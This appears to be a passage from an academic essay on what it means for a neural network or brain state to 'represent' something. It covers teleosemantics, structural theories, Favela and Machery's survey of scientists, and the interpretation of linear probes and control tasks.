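Nicholas Shea's account depends less on biological evolution. He starts from *task functions*, which are outcomes that a system reliably achieves and that natural selection, learning or design has stabilised. He then looks for the relations between internal states and the world that explain the system's success. A unit means "dog" if its correlation with dogs, rather than its correlation with foggy horses, explains how the network performs its task. The content is unsettled when two correlations explain the success equally well.

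Fodor raised a further worry for theories based on evolution. He doubted that natural selection could act on anything as fine-grained as the neurons that respond to one kind of animal. Training does work at that scale, since it adjusts individual weights. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it therefore gives weights functions much as selection gives functions to biological traits, because weights that reduce the error persist. They acknowledge that mutations are random while changes in training are not, but think this makes no difference to teleosemantics, since both processes establish what counts as success. That seems right, and if anything, a record of the training data and the rule for measuring error gives better evidence about a network's functions than biologists usually have about an animal's.

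The record does not always settle the content, however. For the image unit, much depends on what training did with horses in fog.

| Training pictures | Effect of training | Likely content of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Include horses in fog, with the label "horse" | Discourages firing for them | "Dog" |
| Include no horses in fog | Neither encourages nor discourages it | Unsettled between "dog" and "dog or horse in fog" |
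| Include horses in fog, with the label "dog" | Encourages firing for them | "Dog or horse in fog", or "what labellers call a dog" |

The first case offers an answer to Fodor. If a horse in fog had set off the unit during training, the procedure would have changed the weights to make this less likely. Training, rather than whatever happens to trigger the unit, therefore determines which responses count as errors.

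Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, applies this kind of argument to a real form of error. People can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody sees the difference, yet a network classifies it as a gibbon. The network's "gibbon" state could mean "gibbon" or "gibbon or specially altered panda". Poldrack argues that engineers know they trained the network to minimise errors in classifying pictures of objects, so by that standard the answer "gibbon" is wrong. But if the training set contained no such altered pictures, the panda belongs to the second row of the table. Calling the answer an error then assumes that the network's function was to classify pictures in general, not just pictures like those it received. That assumption is reasonable, since training is supposed to prepare a network for new pictures, but the error scores don't establish it.

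Poldrack's answer also works better for outputs than for units in the middle of a network, because labels specify the correct output but not what those units should have done. When the toy network from earlier outputs "are" for "the bus", the label would show that the verb is wrong, but not whether h₁ misrepresented the bus or the next step misused an accurate signal.

The third row raises an objection to more than one theory. If labellers always call foggy horses dogs, a network trained on their labels seems to make the same mistake every time. Theories that define content by what a state tracks tend to count this as a correct response to a wider category. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises this objection against Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. If nothing is really coloured, colour experience is consistently wrong in the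 same way, and a theory of content should at least allow for that possibility.

Engineers choose the labels that give a network its function, so its content might derive from their intentions, as the meaning of a stop sign derives from ours. If so, training can't serve as a model for how thoughts first got their content. This matters less for the robust sense of representation, which excludes correctness conditions that depend on an observer's choice. The engineers' choice is part of the causal history of the weights, and nobody who examines the network later can change it by interpreting the unit differently.

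### Copies and coincidences

Theories that rely on history have a well-known problem with a case Donald Davidson imagined in 1987, in which a bolt of lightning hits a swamp and, by pure chance, leaves behind an exact physical copy of a person. This "Swampman" would behave like an ordinary person, but, as *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, he has no ancestors or history of learning that could give his states functions. The theories therefore imply that he has no thoughts, which many people find hard to believe.

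On a teleosemantic view, a copy of a trained model is not a Swampman, because its unit for dogs can inherit its content along with its weights. The copy has those weights because the original had them, and the original had them because training favoured them, much as a child has a heart that pumps blood because its ancestors' hearts did. The counterpart of Swampman would be a model whose weights were random numbers that happened to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers to every question and respond in the same way to every experiment on its activations, but its states would have no content on a theory that requires a history of selection or learning.

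According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content, but holds that he would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results. The random file could acquire content in the same way if engineers kept training it. If they left its weights fixed, it could not learn from its mistakes, but people might keep running it because its answers were useful, and a generous reading of "stabilised" could include that. Structural theories and Fodor's theory treat the trained model and its accidental twin alike, because structural theories compare a system's present organisation with the world and Fodor's theory concerns present dependencies.

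The case is far-fetched, but it matters in practice. If content depends on history, experiments on a network's activations cannot establish it without evidence about the training data and what training rewarded. Without that evidence, a researcher who finds in a downloaded model a unit that responds to dogs may be able to show what the unit does, but not which of its responses would be errors.

### Matching the structure of the world

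A map represents a city because distances between marks on the paper correspond to distances between streets. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie for the view that mental states likewise represent the world only if their internal structure mirrors its structure. In mathematical terms, the match is a *homomorphism*, a function f from vehicles to things in the world such that, for a relation R between vehicles and a relation S between things,

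R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

An ordinary map meets this condition if R is "lies closer to the top of the page" and S is "lies further north". Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, once preferred a stricter match, in which no two vehicles could stand for the same thing, but now accepts that this ruled out harmless redundancy.

Mallory adds a condition that corresponds to the used sense: the system must have operations that act on the relations between vehicles, since otherwise the match plays no part in what the system does. He argues that attention meets this condition because it calculates how close two activations are and uses the result to set how much one token's numbers affect another's. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have processed into a single list of numbers and have no such operation. Their activations might still match the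 world, but he would not call that structural representation.

The main objection is that the same structure can match many different things. Rotating the four compass points by 90 degrees moves north to east, east to south, and so on, but every point keeps the same neighbours and the same opposite. The relations alone therefore cannot determine whether a state stands for north or for east. Similarly, a photograph of Judy matches her identical twin Trudy just as well, but it is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera.

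An experiment published by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in 2022 shows both the strength and the limits of structure. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with sample answers giving the 1's location. After examples that used only some directions, such as north and east, the model could also identify south and west. It also learned from examples how shades of red correspond to amounts of red, green and blue light, and could then extend the system to blues. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so it had acquired its system of relations between directions and between colours from that text.

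But GPT-3 also handled grids that the researchers had rotated so that the directions no longer had their usual places. The same relations fitted the rotated world as well as the normal one, and the examples in the prompt determined which one applied. This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's conclusion that structure probably has to be combined with some other condition to determine what a state refers to.

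The other condition could be causal. GPT-3 had no direct contact with cats, but cats caused people to write about them, and that text shaped GPT-3's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein think such long chains may be enough. They add that a theory of content should allow for indirect connections anyway. For example, a barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm does not cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both.

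When a long chain connects a state to the world, the question of which link the state represents comes up again. An activation that corresponds to relations between colours also corresponds to relations between colour words, and a language model receives only the words. If every book in the training data put a town on the wrong side of a river, a model that reproduced the error would predict those books better than one that had the geography right, so training would favour the error. If function determines content, this suggests that the model's state is about what the books say. But Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model that has learned some physics will predict a physics textbook better than one that has learned only which words go together.

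Some of a model's states can be about the world while others are only about text, and the example of the mistaken books helps to tell them apart. Writers who have never met agree about where most towns are because the towns are in fact there, so a single model of the geography could explain why predictions about most towns succeed. If a state is involved in many of these successes, its misplacement of one town looks like an error about the world that the model took from its sources. If a state only helps to reproduce one phrase, there is less reason to think it is about anything except that phrase. Correspondence with the structure of text can therefore contribute to content about the world, but only alongside facts about how the text came about and what the model's success depends on. Models that also receive photographs have a more direct connection to the world, which weakens objections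 that assume a model has only text.

### Earning the name

A state could carry information and affect behaviour and still not be worth calling a representation. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey argued that a representation must do a recognisably representational job, and that most of the supposed representations in cognitive science fail to meet this "job description". Poldrack illustrates the worry with cells in the pancreas that respond to blood sugar. Their electrical activity looks strikingly like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar in the way that a brain represents the content of a thought. They are only *receptors*, meaning that something triggers them and they trigger something else. A unit in a neural network is also a receptor if we can replace "represents dogs" with "responds to dogs" and lose nothing from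 the explanation.

Poldrack argues that artificial networks meet philosophers' requirements for a representation. He accepts that an activation doesn't represent something merely because that thing reliably triggers it, and he relies more on how activations are organised. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and later layers to more complex ones, which reflects how objects are made of parts. A network can also map many noisy versions of a photograph to the same region of its activation space, so that later stages can treat them as the same object. He thinks these functions can't be understood without the idea of representation.

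He then argues that no intelligent system could do without representations. His example is a greyscale photograph of his cat. It has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so the number of possible pictures of that size is 256 to the power of about 1.5 million. No network could memorise an answer for each. A network can recognise a new picture only by relying on regularities in the world, such as the fact that a cat remains a cat when it moves slightly to the left.

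This argument shows that a successful network must suit the structure of the world, but not that any particular activation represents that structure. Lungs, for example, suit the composition of air without representing it. Some of a network's fit comes from its design. Image networks often combine neighbouring pixels first, which works because nearby parts of a scene tend to belong together. The design relies on this fact but has no state that could be true or false about it.

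Another of Poldrack's requirements comes closer to what Ramsey had in mind. A representation should be able to do its job when the thing it represents is absent, as a map can guide a traveller who has not yet reached the city. Philosophers call this *decoupling*. His evidence comes from animals and people, and includes experiments in which researchers stimulated cells in a mouse's visual cortex and made it behave as though it saw something that was not there. He argues that this counts even though the stimulation comes from outside. The equivalent in a network is setting an activation by hand, which intervention experiments rely on. But stimulating a receptor also produces its usual effect without its usual cause. The pancreas cells, if stimulated artificially, could release insulin when no sugar was present. A stronger case would be a system that produces the state itself and uses it to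 work something out about an absent object. A language model may do this when a question concerns a town that the prompt describes only indirectly.

Frances Egan questions whether the search for an objective job is necessary. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* summarises her 2014 account as saying that content is something theorists assign to a system's states, not a property the states have in themselves. On this view, the unit in the image network computes the same function of its inputs whatever anyone calls it. Someone who wants to search a photo collection may call it a dog unit, while someone who wants to know why it fails in bad weather may prefer "dog or horse in fog", and there is no further fact about which description is right.

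This view deals with the disjunction problem by giving up the assumption that created it, and it suits much of what engineers do. But it implies that a network can be wrong only relative to somebody's purposes, so nothing represents in the robust sense. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* also points out that even if content is an interpretation, one can still ask why some physical systems are suitable for it and others are not.

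### Whether the theories assume what they explain

The same 2026 paper argues more generally that theories of content explain why a state represents one thing and not another, but that philosophers who use them to explain how a system first came to represent anything start from a system that already does. Natural selection involves no representation, so the difficulty for teleosemantics lies in the consumer, the rest of the organism, which gives a state its content by using it as a guide. The theory therefore needs an organism whose parts already use states in that way. Explaining how they came to do so by an earlier, simpler form of guidance leaves that earlier form unexplained. The paper compares this to explaining the first self-copying molecule by genetic copying.

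Trained networks are a good place to test the charge, since researchers can save the weights at every stage of training. Before training, h₁ in a network like the toy one responds more or less at random, and nobody would say that the next layer uses it as a guide to plurality. Training then makes h₁ depend on whether the subject is plural, and makes the verb depend on h₁. This description does not assume that the network already represents something.

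*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* accepts that training can produce what it calls statistical encodings from scratch, but denies that these are enough for representation. In its sense, a representation must affect later processing through what it is about, and not just through its place in a statistical pattern. The paper suggests looking at cases where the two diverge, and cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse when the usual word associations no longer pointed to the right answer. Those results are weak evidence about newer models. The more basic disagreement is whether sensitivity to content requires anything beyond use shaped by training. Teleosemanticists can say that it does not, and if they are right, the gap the paper describes does not exist. If something more is required, the paper is right that their theory has not explained where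 representation comes from, but it still needs to specify what that is.

Philosophers disagree about how much progress these theories have made. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes a conversation with three people connected with Rutgers University. They took it as accepted wisdom there that the project had failed and that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author, however, thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress.

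Philosophers therefore do not share a single definition of "representation". Some require a representation to have a certain history, others require a certain present structure, and they assign different contents to the same unit. They all try to explain what makes it a mistake when a state that represents dogs occurs with no dog present, which measuring information does not settle. Egan answers that only our purposes make it a mistake, while the others look for an explanation in the system, its past or its surroundings.

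## What researchers say when surveyed

Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, philosophers who study the sciences of the mind, ran a survey to find out when working scientists would call something a representation. Published definitions show only how authors use the term when they choose their words carefully, and theories of content show only what philosophers think it should require. The survey was about brains, not artificial networks, but it tested conditions that also separate the four senses of "represents": dependence on a stimulus, use by the rest of the system, and the possibility of error.

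In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) give examples of the uses of "representation" that puzzled them. One article on finger movement applies the word to a diagram, to what the cerebral cortex does and to something "well-represented in neural state space". They borrowed a method from linguistics called elicitation rather than asking scientists for a definition. Participants apply a word to a described case, and the researcher infers from their answers what they think must be true for the word to apply.

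### Who took part

Research assistants collected addresses from university websites, and Favela and Machery sent 14,338 recruitment emails, though university servers blocked many of them. They also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. In total, 736 people completed the survey. The paper's summary gives that number, but the analysis covers only 520 of those people.

| Group | Number analysed | In the United States | With a PhD |
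|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | 177 | 88% | 62% |
| Psychologists | 159 | 87% | 52% |
| Philosophers | 184 | 56% | 74% |
| Total | 520 | | |

Favela and Machery excluded people who were neither graduate students nor researchers, who could not say at the end what the survey had been about, or who gave the same numerical answer to everything. They had preregistered these rules, or put them on public record beforehand. They also left out the cognitive scientists, which they had not planned to do, because only 52 had taken part, too few to analyse as a group.

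The sample has obvious weaknesses. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and those with strong opinions about representation may have been more likely to accept it. Favela and Machery call the participants international, but nearly nine in ten of the scientists were in the United States. The results did not change when they repeated the analysis with only the participants who had a PhD.

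### Six descriptions of the same brain activity

Each participant read about four imaginary experiments, in random order. In a typical one, people look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while an instrument records activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Participants saw drawings of the set-up and a graph of the recorded signal, then rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), with 4 meaning "neither agree nor disagree".

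Two of the six descriptions were causal (the activity *responds to* the stimulus or *processes* it), and one was informational (the activity *carries information about* the stimulus). The other three were that the activity *represents* the stimulus, *is about* it, or *identifies* it. Favela and Machery call these three intentional because they present the activity as standing for something.

Each experiment tested a different condition that a representation might have to meet:

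- Study 1 concerned scale. Half the participants read about a single neuron and half about a whole brain area.
- Study 2 concerned specificity. The area responded only to faces, or to both faces and houses.
- Study 3 concerned function. Participants learned only that the area's activity went with faces, or also that the area belonged to a wider network involved in recognising them.
- Study 4 concerned error. An area that responds to faces responded, once, to a house, and participants rated descriptions of this response as a mistake, for example as a misrepresentation.

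Favela and Machery expected scientists to treat all six descriptions alike and to be willing to speak of misrepresentation. Both predictions failed.

### Agreement about cognition, neutrality about cases

Near the end of the survey, very large majorities of all three groups answered yes to the yes-or-no question "Does cognition involve representations?" But when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether particular brain activity represented a face, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They were equally non-committal about whether the activity "is about" or "identifies" a face, though they accepted that it responded to faces, processed them and carried information about them. Answers clustered around the middle of the scale, so the neutral average was not the result of two opposed camps cancelling out.

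η² measures the size of each effect as the share of the total variation in the ratings associated with a given factor. Favela and Machery called a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and "suggestive" if it was between 0.005 and 0.05. An asterisk marks the suggestive results here.

| Study | Which description | Which discipline | What the participants read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scale | 20% | 0.3%* | 0.1% or less (not significant) |
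| 2. Specificity | 23% | 0.2%* | 3% |
| 3. Function | 19% | 0.2%* | 0.2%* |
| 4. Error | 2% | 2% | All read the same account |

In the first three studies, the choice of words affected ratings far more than the rater's profession did. Whether the activity came from one neuron or a whole area made almost no difference. Favela and Machery conclude that scientists have no fixed idea of the scale at which representations occur. That need not be a flaw, since someone who thinks that both a neuron and an area can be vehicles would also rate them the same.

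Specificity had a clearer effect. Psychologists agreed more readily that the area represented faces when it responded to nothing else (t = 5.7, p < 0.001). Among neuroscientists the difference fell just short even of "suggestive" (t = 1.90, p = 0.059). The paper gives the sizes of these two effects as d = 0.3 and d = 0.1, where d is the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations. Those figures look too small. For two separate groups,

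d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With about 80 psychologists in each condition, this gives an effect of 5.7 × 0.158, or 0.9, which is large. With about 88 neuroscientists in each, it gives 0.3, which would be worth knowing about if it is real. The survey included too few neuroscientists to establish whether they are indifferent to specificity.

The effect of specificity is compatible with psychologists using only the information sense, because a more specific response can carry more information. Suppose that a third of the pictures are faces, a third houses and a third cars. An area that fires only for faces supplies 0.92 bits about whether the picture is a face, while an area that fires for both faces and houses supplies 0.25 bits. Both areas represent faces in the information sense, and psychologists may have been responding only to the difference in amount.

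Evidence of function made no detectable difference to whether participants said the area represented faces. This result bears most directly on the used sense, but it is easy to read too much into it. Each condition had 88 neuroscientists, so a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations would not have counted even as suggestive. Participants who recognised the fusiform face area from the description would also have known that it belongs to a larger system for recognising faces, so they may have learned little from the additional diagrams.

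Another reason for caution about the differences between disciplines is that their p-values are probably too low. In each study, 520 participants gave six ratings each, for a total of 3,120. The tests in the first three studies report 3,083 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left after estimating the averages. This is so close to the number of ratings that it suggests the calculation treated every rating as if it came from a different person. But we learn less about philosophers from six answers by one philosopher than from one answer by each of six. Study 4 has the largest difference between disciplines, with F = 26.6. If each person's six answers were nearly identical, the correct F would be about a sixth of that, and the p-value would be near 0.01, above the 0.005 threshold. This problem does not affect the finding that some descriptions are more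 acceptable than others, because every participant rated all six.

### What a neutral answer means

Favela and Machery tentatively conclude in their published paper that "representation" may express an imprecise concept, since scientists seem unsure what brain activity must be like to count as a representation. Their earlier preprint, *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), more bluntly calls the usage unclear and confused. They use both words again in their *Precis* of the paper for a philosophy blog, where they also discuss whether scientists should reform the concept, abandon it or live with its imprecision.

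However, a respondent can also give a neutral answer because they understand the word but want more evidence. A neuroscientist with a demanding idea of representation, for example, might think that a few lines and a graph did not supply enough. If so, adding relevant evidence should change the answers. Specificity did change the psychologists' answers considerably, which is hard to reconcile with their having no idea what the word requires. Function did not, which supports Favela and Machery, although a clearer test of function might give a different result.

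Ben Baker suggests one such test in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*. Study 3 defined a part's function as whatever it contributes to a larger system, not by the history-based notion that teleosemantics relies on. Baker would compare activity that plays a role in a small process found in one species with activity that plays a role in a large, evolutionarily old process. Participants would be more likely to assume that the older process had helped animals survive, and their ratings would show whether that assumption affects their use of "represents". In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubt that mentioning evolution would have changed the results, but accept that only an experiment could settle the question.

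Philosophers were also uncertain, on average, whether the intentional descriptions applied. Most philosophers who work on content could say at length what they require of a representation, and some would require a history of selection, which no version of the story supplied. They could therefore have a precise concept of representation and still give neutral ratings. If that explains their ratings, the same ratings from neuroscientists cannot establish that their concept is imprecise without further evidence. The survey does not separate philosophers with a worked-out theory from those in other areas who have never needed one, so we can conclude only that neutral ratings are compatible with a precise concept.

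In his *Commentary* on the survey, Andrew Richmond (2023) accepts that scientists may be unable to sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but denies that this makes the concept of representation defective. He points out that scientific concepts have uses besides sorting. Researchers who model traffic with fluid mechanics do not believe that traffic is a fluid. They use the concept because its equations turn out to apply. Asking them whether they agree that "the traffic is a fluid" would not reveal what the concept contributes. Richmond prefers the approach of Tania Lombrozo's research on the concept of function, which examines what predictions and generalisations people can make once they have described something in terms of its function.

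The comparison with traffic is imperfect, because everyone knows that traffic is not literally a fluid, whereas neuroscientists write that cells represent things and do not usually mark this as a figure of speech. Still, Richmond identifies a real gap in the argument, since Favela and Machery measured only how well the concept classifies cases, and a concept that does this poorly could still be good at suggesting experiments. In their reply to Baker, Favela and Machery agree that neuroscientists who attribute content to brain states should not be understood literally. If that is right, participants who declined to endorse "represents" as a literal description might have understood their own usage fairly well.

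Favela and Machery also give a reason to think that imprecision does harm. Brain scans show that areas involved in movement and perception become active when people think about certain concepts. Some researchers consider this activity part of the concepts' representations, while critics call it incidental. Favela and Machery think the dispute is unlikely to end until the two sides are clearer about what a representation is. That seems partly right, but the dispute is largely about whether thinking depends on the activity or merely coincides with it, which researchers could investigate by disrupting the areas and testing whether thought suffers. A clearer definition would help them see that they need this experiment, but they would still have to run it.

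A researcher can also consistently say that cognition involves representations while being unsure whether one brain area's response to a face is an example. Inman Harvey, a researcher familiar with similar disputes in artificial intelligence, made a related point in a comment on the *Precis*. Two scientists may appear to agree by answering yes but have quite different views, one thinking that representations help to explain cognition and the other that they are among the things a theory of cognition has to explain.

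### "Represents" and "carries information"

The survey can test whether neuroscientists use "represents" simply to mean "carries information about". Frances Egan, who regards content as something theorists assign, argued that neuroscientists have a purely causal or informational notion in mind, in a podcast discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* She thinks they choose the more loaded word because it connects their work to the abilities they want to explain, such as grasping a cup without knocking it over.

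Machery replied that the ratings count against this. Participants readily accepted "carries information about" but hesitated over "represents", so they were not treating the two as synonyms. This is probably the survey's most useful result for comparing the fields. It suggests that, when scientists stop to consider a case, the information sense does not capture what they mean by "represents".

The neurologist and neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that the survey may have created the distinction. In his experience, neuroscientists constantly switch between the two expressions and notice a difference only when made to choose. Richmond raises a similar worry in a footnote, suggesting that participants may have been cautious because the people asking were philosophers, who are known to be particular about this word. *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, a published article, offers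 Krakauer some support. It observes that in many studies that decode brain activity, one could replace "represent" with "process" without losing any meaning, although some authors clearly intend something stronger.

The ratings for "processes" don't fit neatly into the division between causal and intentional descriptions. In Study 1, neuroscientists rated "is about" and "processes" similarly, and the difference between their ratings for "represents" and "processes" was only suggestive. The latter difference was clearer among psychologists. Because the ratings for "is about" were close to those for the causal terms, Baker suggests that some scientists may understand even aboutness causally.

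All six descriptions also used verbs, and neutral ratings of the verb are compatible with very free use of the noun. Paul Middlebrooks, a neuroscientist and the podcast's host, said that he and his colleagues often call the shape of the recorded activity a "representation" without considering what it might be about. He added that people use the word in the same way for deep learning networks, which matches the looser use of the noun in machine-learning papers.

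### Reluctance to call the brain wrong

In Study 4, neuroscientists and psychologists on average disagreed with the claim that the area's single response to a house was a mistake. Since philosophers usually hold that a representation must be capable of error, Favela and Machery infer that the scientists do not distinguish representations from natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire.

This inference is doubtful for three reasons. First, the choice of description explained only 2% of the variation, compared with about 20% in the other studies. Participants resisted the idea of a mistake under every description, including the causal ones, so their reluctance was not specific to the word "misrepresents". Second, philosophers were also reluctant, though less so than the scientists, and they can hardly have overlooked a distinction that their own theories depend on. Third, "misrepresents"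 makes a stronger claim than "represents", because an area can misrepresent a house only if it represents something. People who were unsure about the weaker claim had good reason to hesitate over the stronger one.

The disjunction problem suggests another explanation. A neuroscientist who sees a "face area" respond to a house could conclude that the area has made an error, or that it was never exclusively about faces. One unexplained response is little evidence for either, and it might also be noise in the recording. A reader of the *Precis* suggested that scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area does before they say it has made an error. The published reply conceded that the data cannot rule this out. It added only that the area is well known for its role in processing faces, so responding to a house does not seem to be its function.

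The result therefore leaves open whether scientists think brain activity can be mistaken at all. A better test would describe an error with consequences, like Shea's example of the rat that fails to reach its food. For example, the area might respond to a house in poor light, and the person might then report seeing a face. If scientists still refused to call this misrepresentation, the case that they confuse representations with natural signs would be much stronger.

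### What the survey implies for engineers

The survey gives little support to the idea that philosophers have a strict concept of representation and scientists a loose one. Discipline accounted for no more than 0.3% of the variation in the first three studies, and philosophers hesitated in roughly the same places as everyone else. Similar ratings do not prove that the groups share a concept, because a philosopher and a neuroscientist could both choose 4 for different reasons. But if scientists applied "represents" much more freely than philosophers, their ratings should have differed more. The groups were too small to compare specialisms within neuroscience, where a computational neuroscientist might well answer differently from someone who studies cells.

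In an older survey of a narrower group, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) surveyed authors in two areas of neuroscience: research on place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and the use of statistical programs to find patterns in brain scans. He wanted to derive criteria from scientists' usage that could distinguish genuine neural representations from doubtful ones. His approach assumes that this usage contains consistent standards, whereas Favela and Machery tested whether it does. Vilarroya also remarks that the lack of an agreed definition has not held research back, which fits Richmond's view that a concept can be useful without sorting cases cleanly. Because he surveyed people who publish on particular kinds of representation, his approach is better suited to studying specialised usage, but it cannot show whether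 psychologists or philosophers would judge the same cases differently.

Neither survey measures how engineers use the word. Favela and Machery's assistants at first collected computer scientists' addresses too, but later set them aside. When Harvey remarked that the sample included no obvious AI researchers, the reply on the blog described the narrow range of participants as a limitation and explained that recruiting scientists had been hard. There seems to be no later survey that includes machine-learning researchers. Any claim about what most engineers mean by "representation" therefore still depends on their papers, where the careful wording may not match how they would judge a case.

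Such a survey would be easier to design for artificial networks than for brains, because the description could include everything important. Participants could see the toy network that chooses between "is" and "are", with all its weights, and rate whether h₁ and h₂ each represent the plurality of the noun. Engineers who rated the two alike would be using the information or usable sense, and those who accepted only h₁, the unit that affects the verb, would be using the used sense. Participants could also be asked whether h₁ misrepresents "the bus", before and after being told that training had penalised the network for treating singular nouns as plural. If the engineers' answers changed, they would be taking account of the kind of fact on which teleosemantics bases correctness.

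## Decoding experiments: what information an activation carries

Engineers who claim that layer 12 represents whether a sentence's subject is plural usually base the claim on a decoding experiment. They train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict a property of the input from the network's activations alone. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes and used them to predict what a photograph showed from the activations of two image-recognition networks.

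### Training and testing a probe

An experiment on plurality starts with a few thousand sentences that somebody has labelled "singular subject" or "plural subject". The researcher runs each sentence through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activation r at one layer and one token. The probe receives r but not the sentence. A linear probe applies the weighted-sum test, with weights w and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

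p(plural | r) = σ(w·r + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the penalty for each sentence, −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

That accuracy means little without a baseline. If 70% of the test sentences have singular subjects, a program that always answers "singular" is right 70% of the time. A more demanding baseline is a second probe trained on something simpler than layer 12, such as a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every sentence, or the activations of a network with random weights. A linear probe that clearly beats these baselines supports the claim about layer 12 in the usable sense, and therefore in the information sense.

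A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a format that the probe cannot decode. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) compares a probe to a child following the clues in a scavenger hunt. An adult could surely follow any clues the child can, and might succeed where the child fails. Yetman concludes that the network can exploit whatever a simple probe can decode. That is reasonable as a claim about what a network could learn to do, but a trained network may have no later stage that uses the activation, as with BERT's layer-12 activation at "boy".

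### Memorising the answers

A probe with many weights may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has computed. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it detects the word "walk", regardless of its role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags and compared the results with those from a *control task*. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, *selectivity*, is the probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

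| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predicted real grammatical tags almost equally well. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer had scored well partly because each word's identity was easier to read from it.

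Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe should not be penalised for it. They added that the control task removes ambiguity, since it would make "love" always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a further difficulty, which is that accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as on the probe. This accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a network with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to count the bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe, so that a probe's complexity counts against it.

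Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks as a baseline in 2026, and add that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the intended property. The second claim is too strong, because a control task detects a probe that memorises words but not one that has learned a general rule about some other property.

### Why every layer carries everything

Pimentel and colleagues also had a more basic objection, which concerns what probes measure. They proposed that probing should estimate the mutual information between an activation R and a property T, such as a word's part of speech. A probe's average penalty on new sentences gives a lower bound:

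I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − average penalty

On this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex, because it brings the estimate closest to the true value. But mathematics already settles the true value. The rule that processing cannot add information, called the *data-processing inequality*, holds for any function g of any data X:

I(T;g(X)) ≤ I(T;X)

Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the activations that BERT computes from it. Since BERT(S) is a function of S,

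I(T;BERT(S)) ≤ I(T;S)

Now assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. There is then a function BERT⁻¹ that recovers the sentence from the activations, and applying the inequality to that function gives

I(T;S) = I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) ≤ I(T;BERT(S))

BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about the part of speech, or any other property, as the sentence itself, because neither can hold more than the other.

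Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce the same activation, and consider this mild. All possible sentences can be numbered one by one, but there are too many lists of real numbers to number that way, so two sentences have essentially no chance of producing the same list. They set aside the limited precision with which computers store numbers. They also assume that even a single word's activation is unique to its sentence and position, which would make that one activation enough to recover the whole sentence.

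The derivation doesn't depend on training, so it also holds for a version of BERT with random weights, provided that different sentences produce different activations. In the information sense, an untrained network therefore represents plurality as fully as a trained one does, and layer 1 represents it as fully as layer 12. In this sense, the claim that layer 12 represents plurality is true before anyone runs an experiment, although an engineer who reports it means to report a discovery.

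Pimentel and colleagues inferred that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the network. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded instead, in *Conditional probing* (2021), that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. They point out that, by this measure, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, because mutual information doesn't account for the work of decrypting it.

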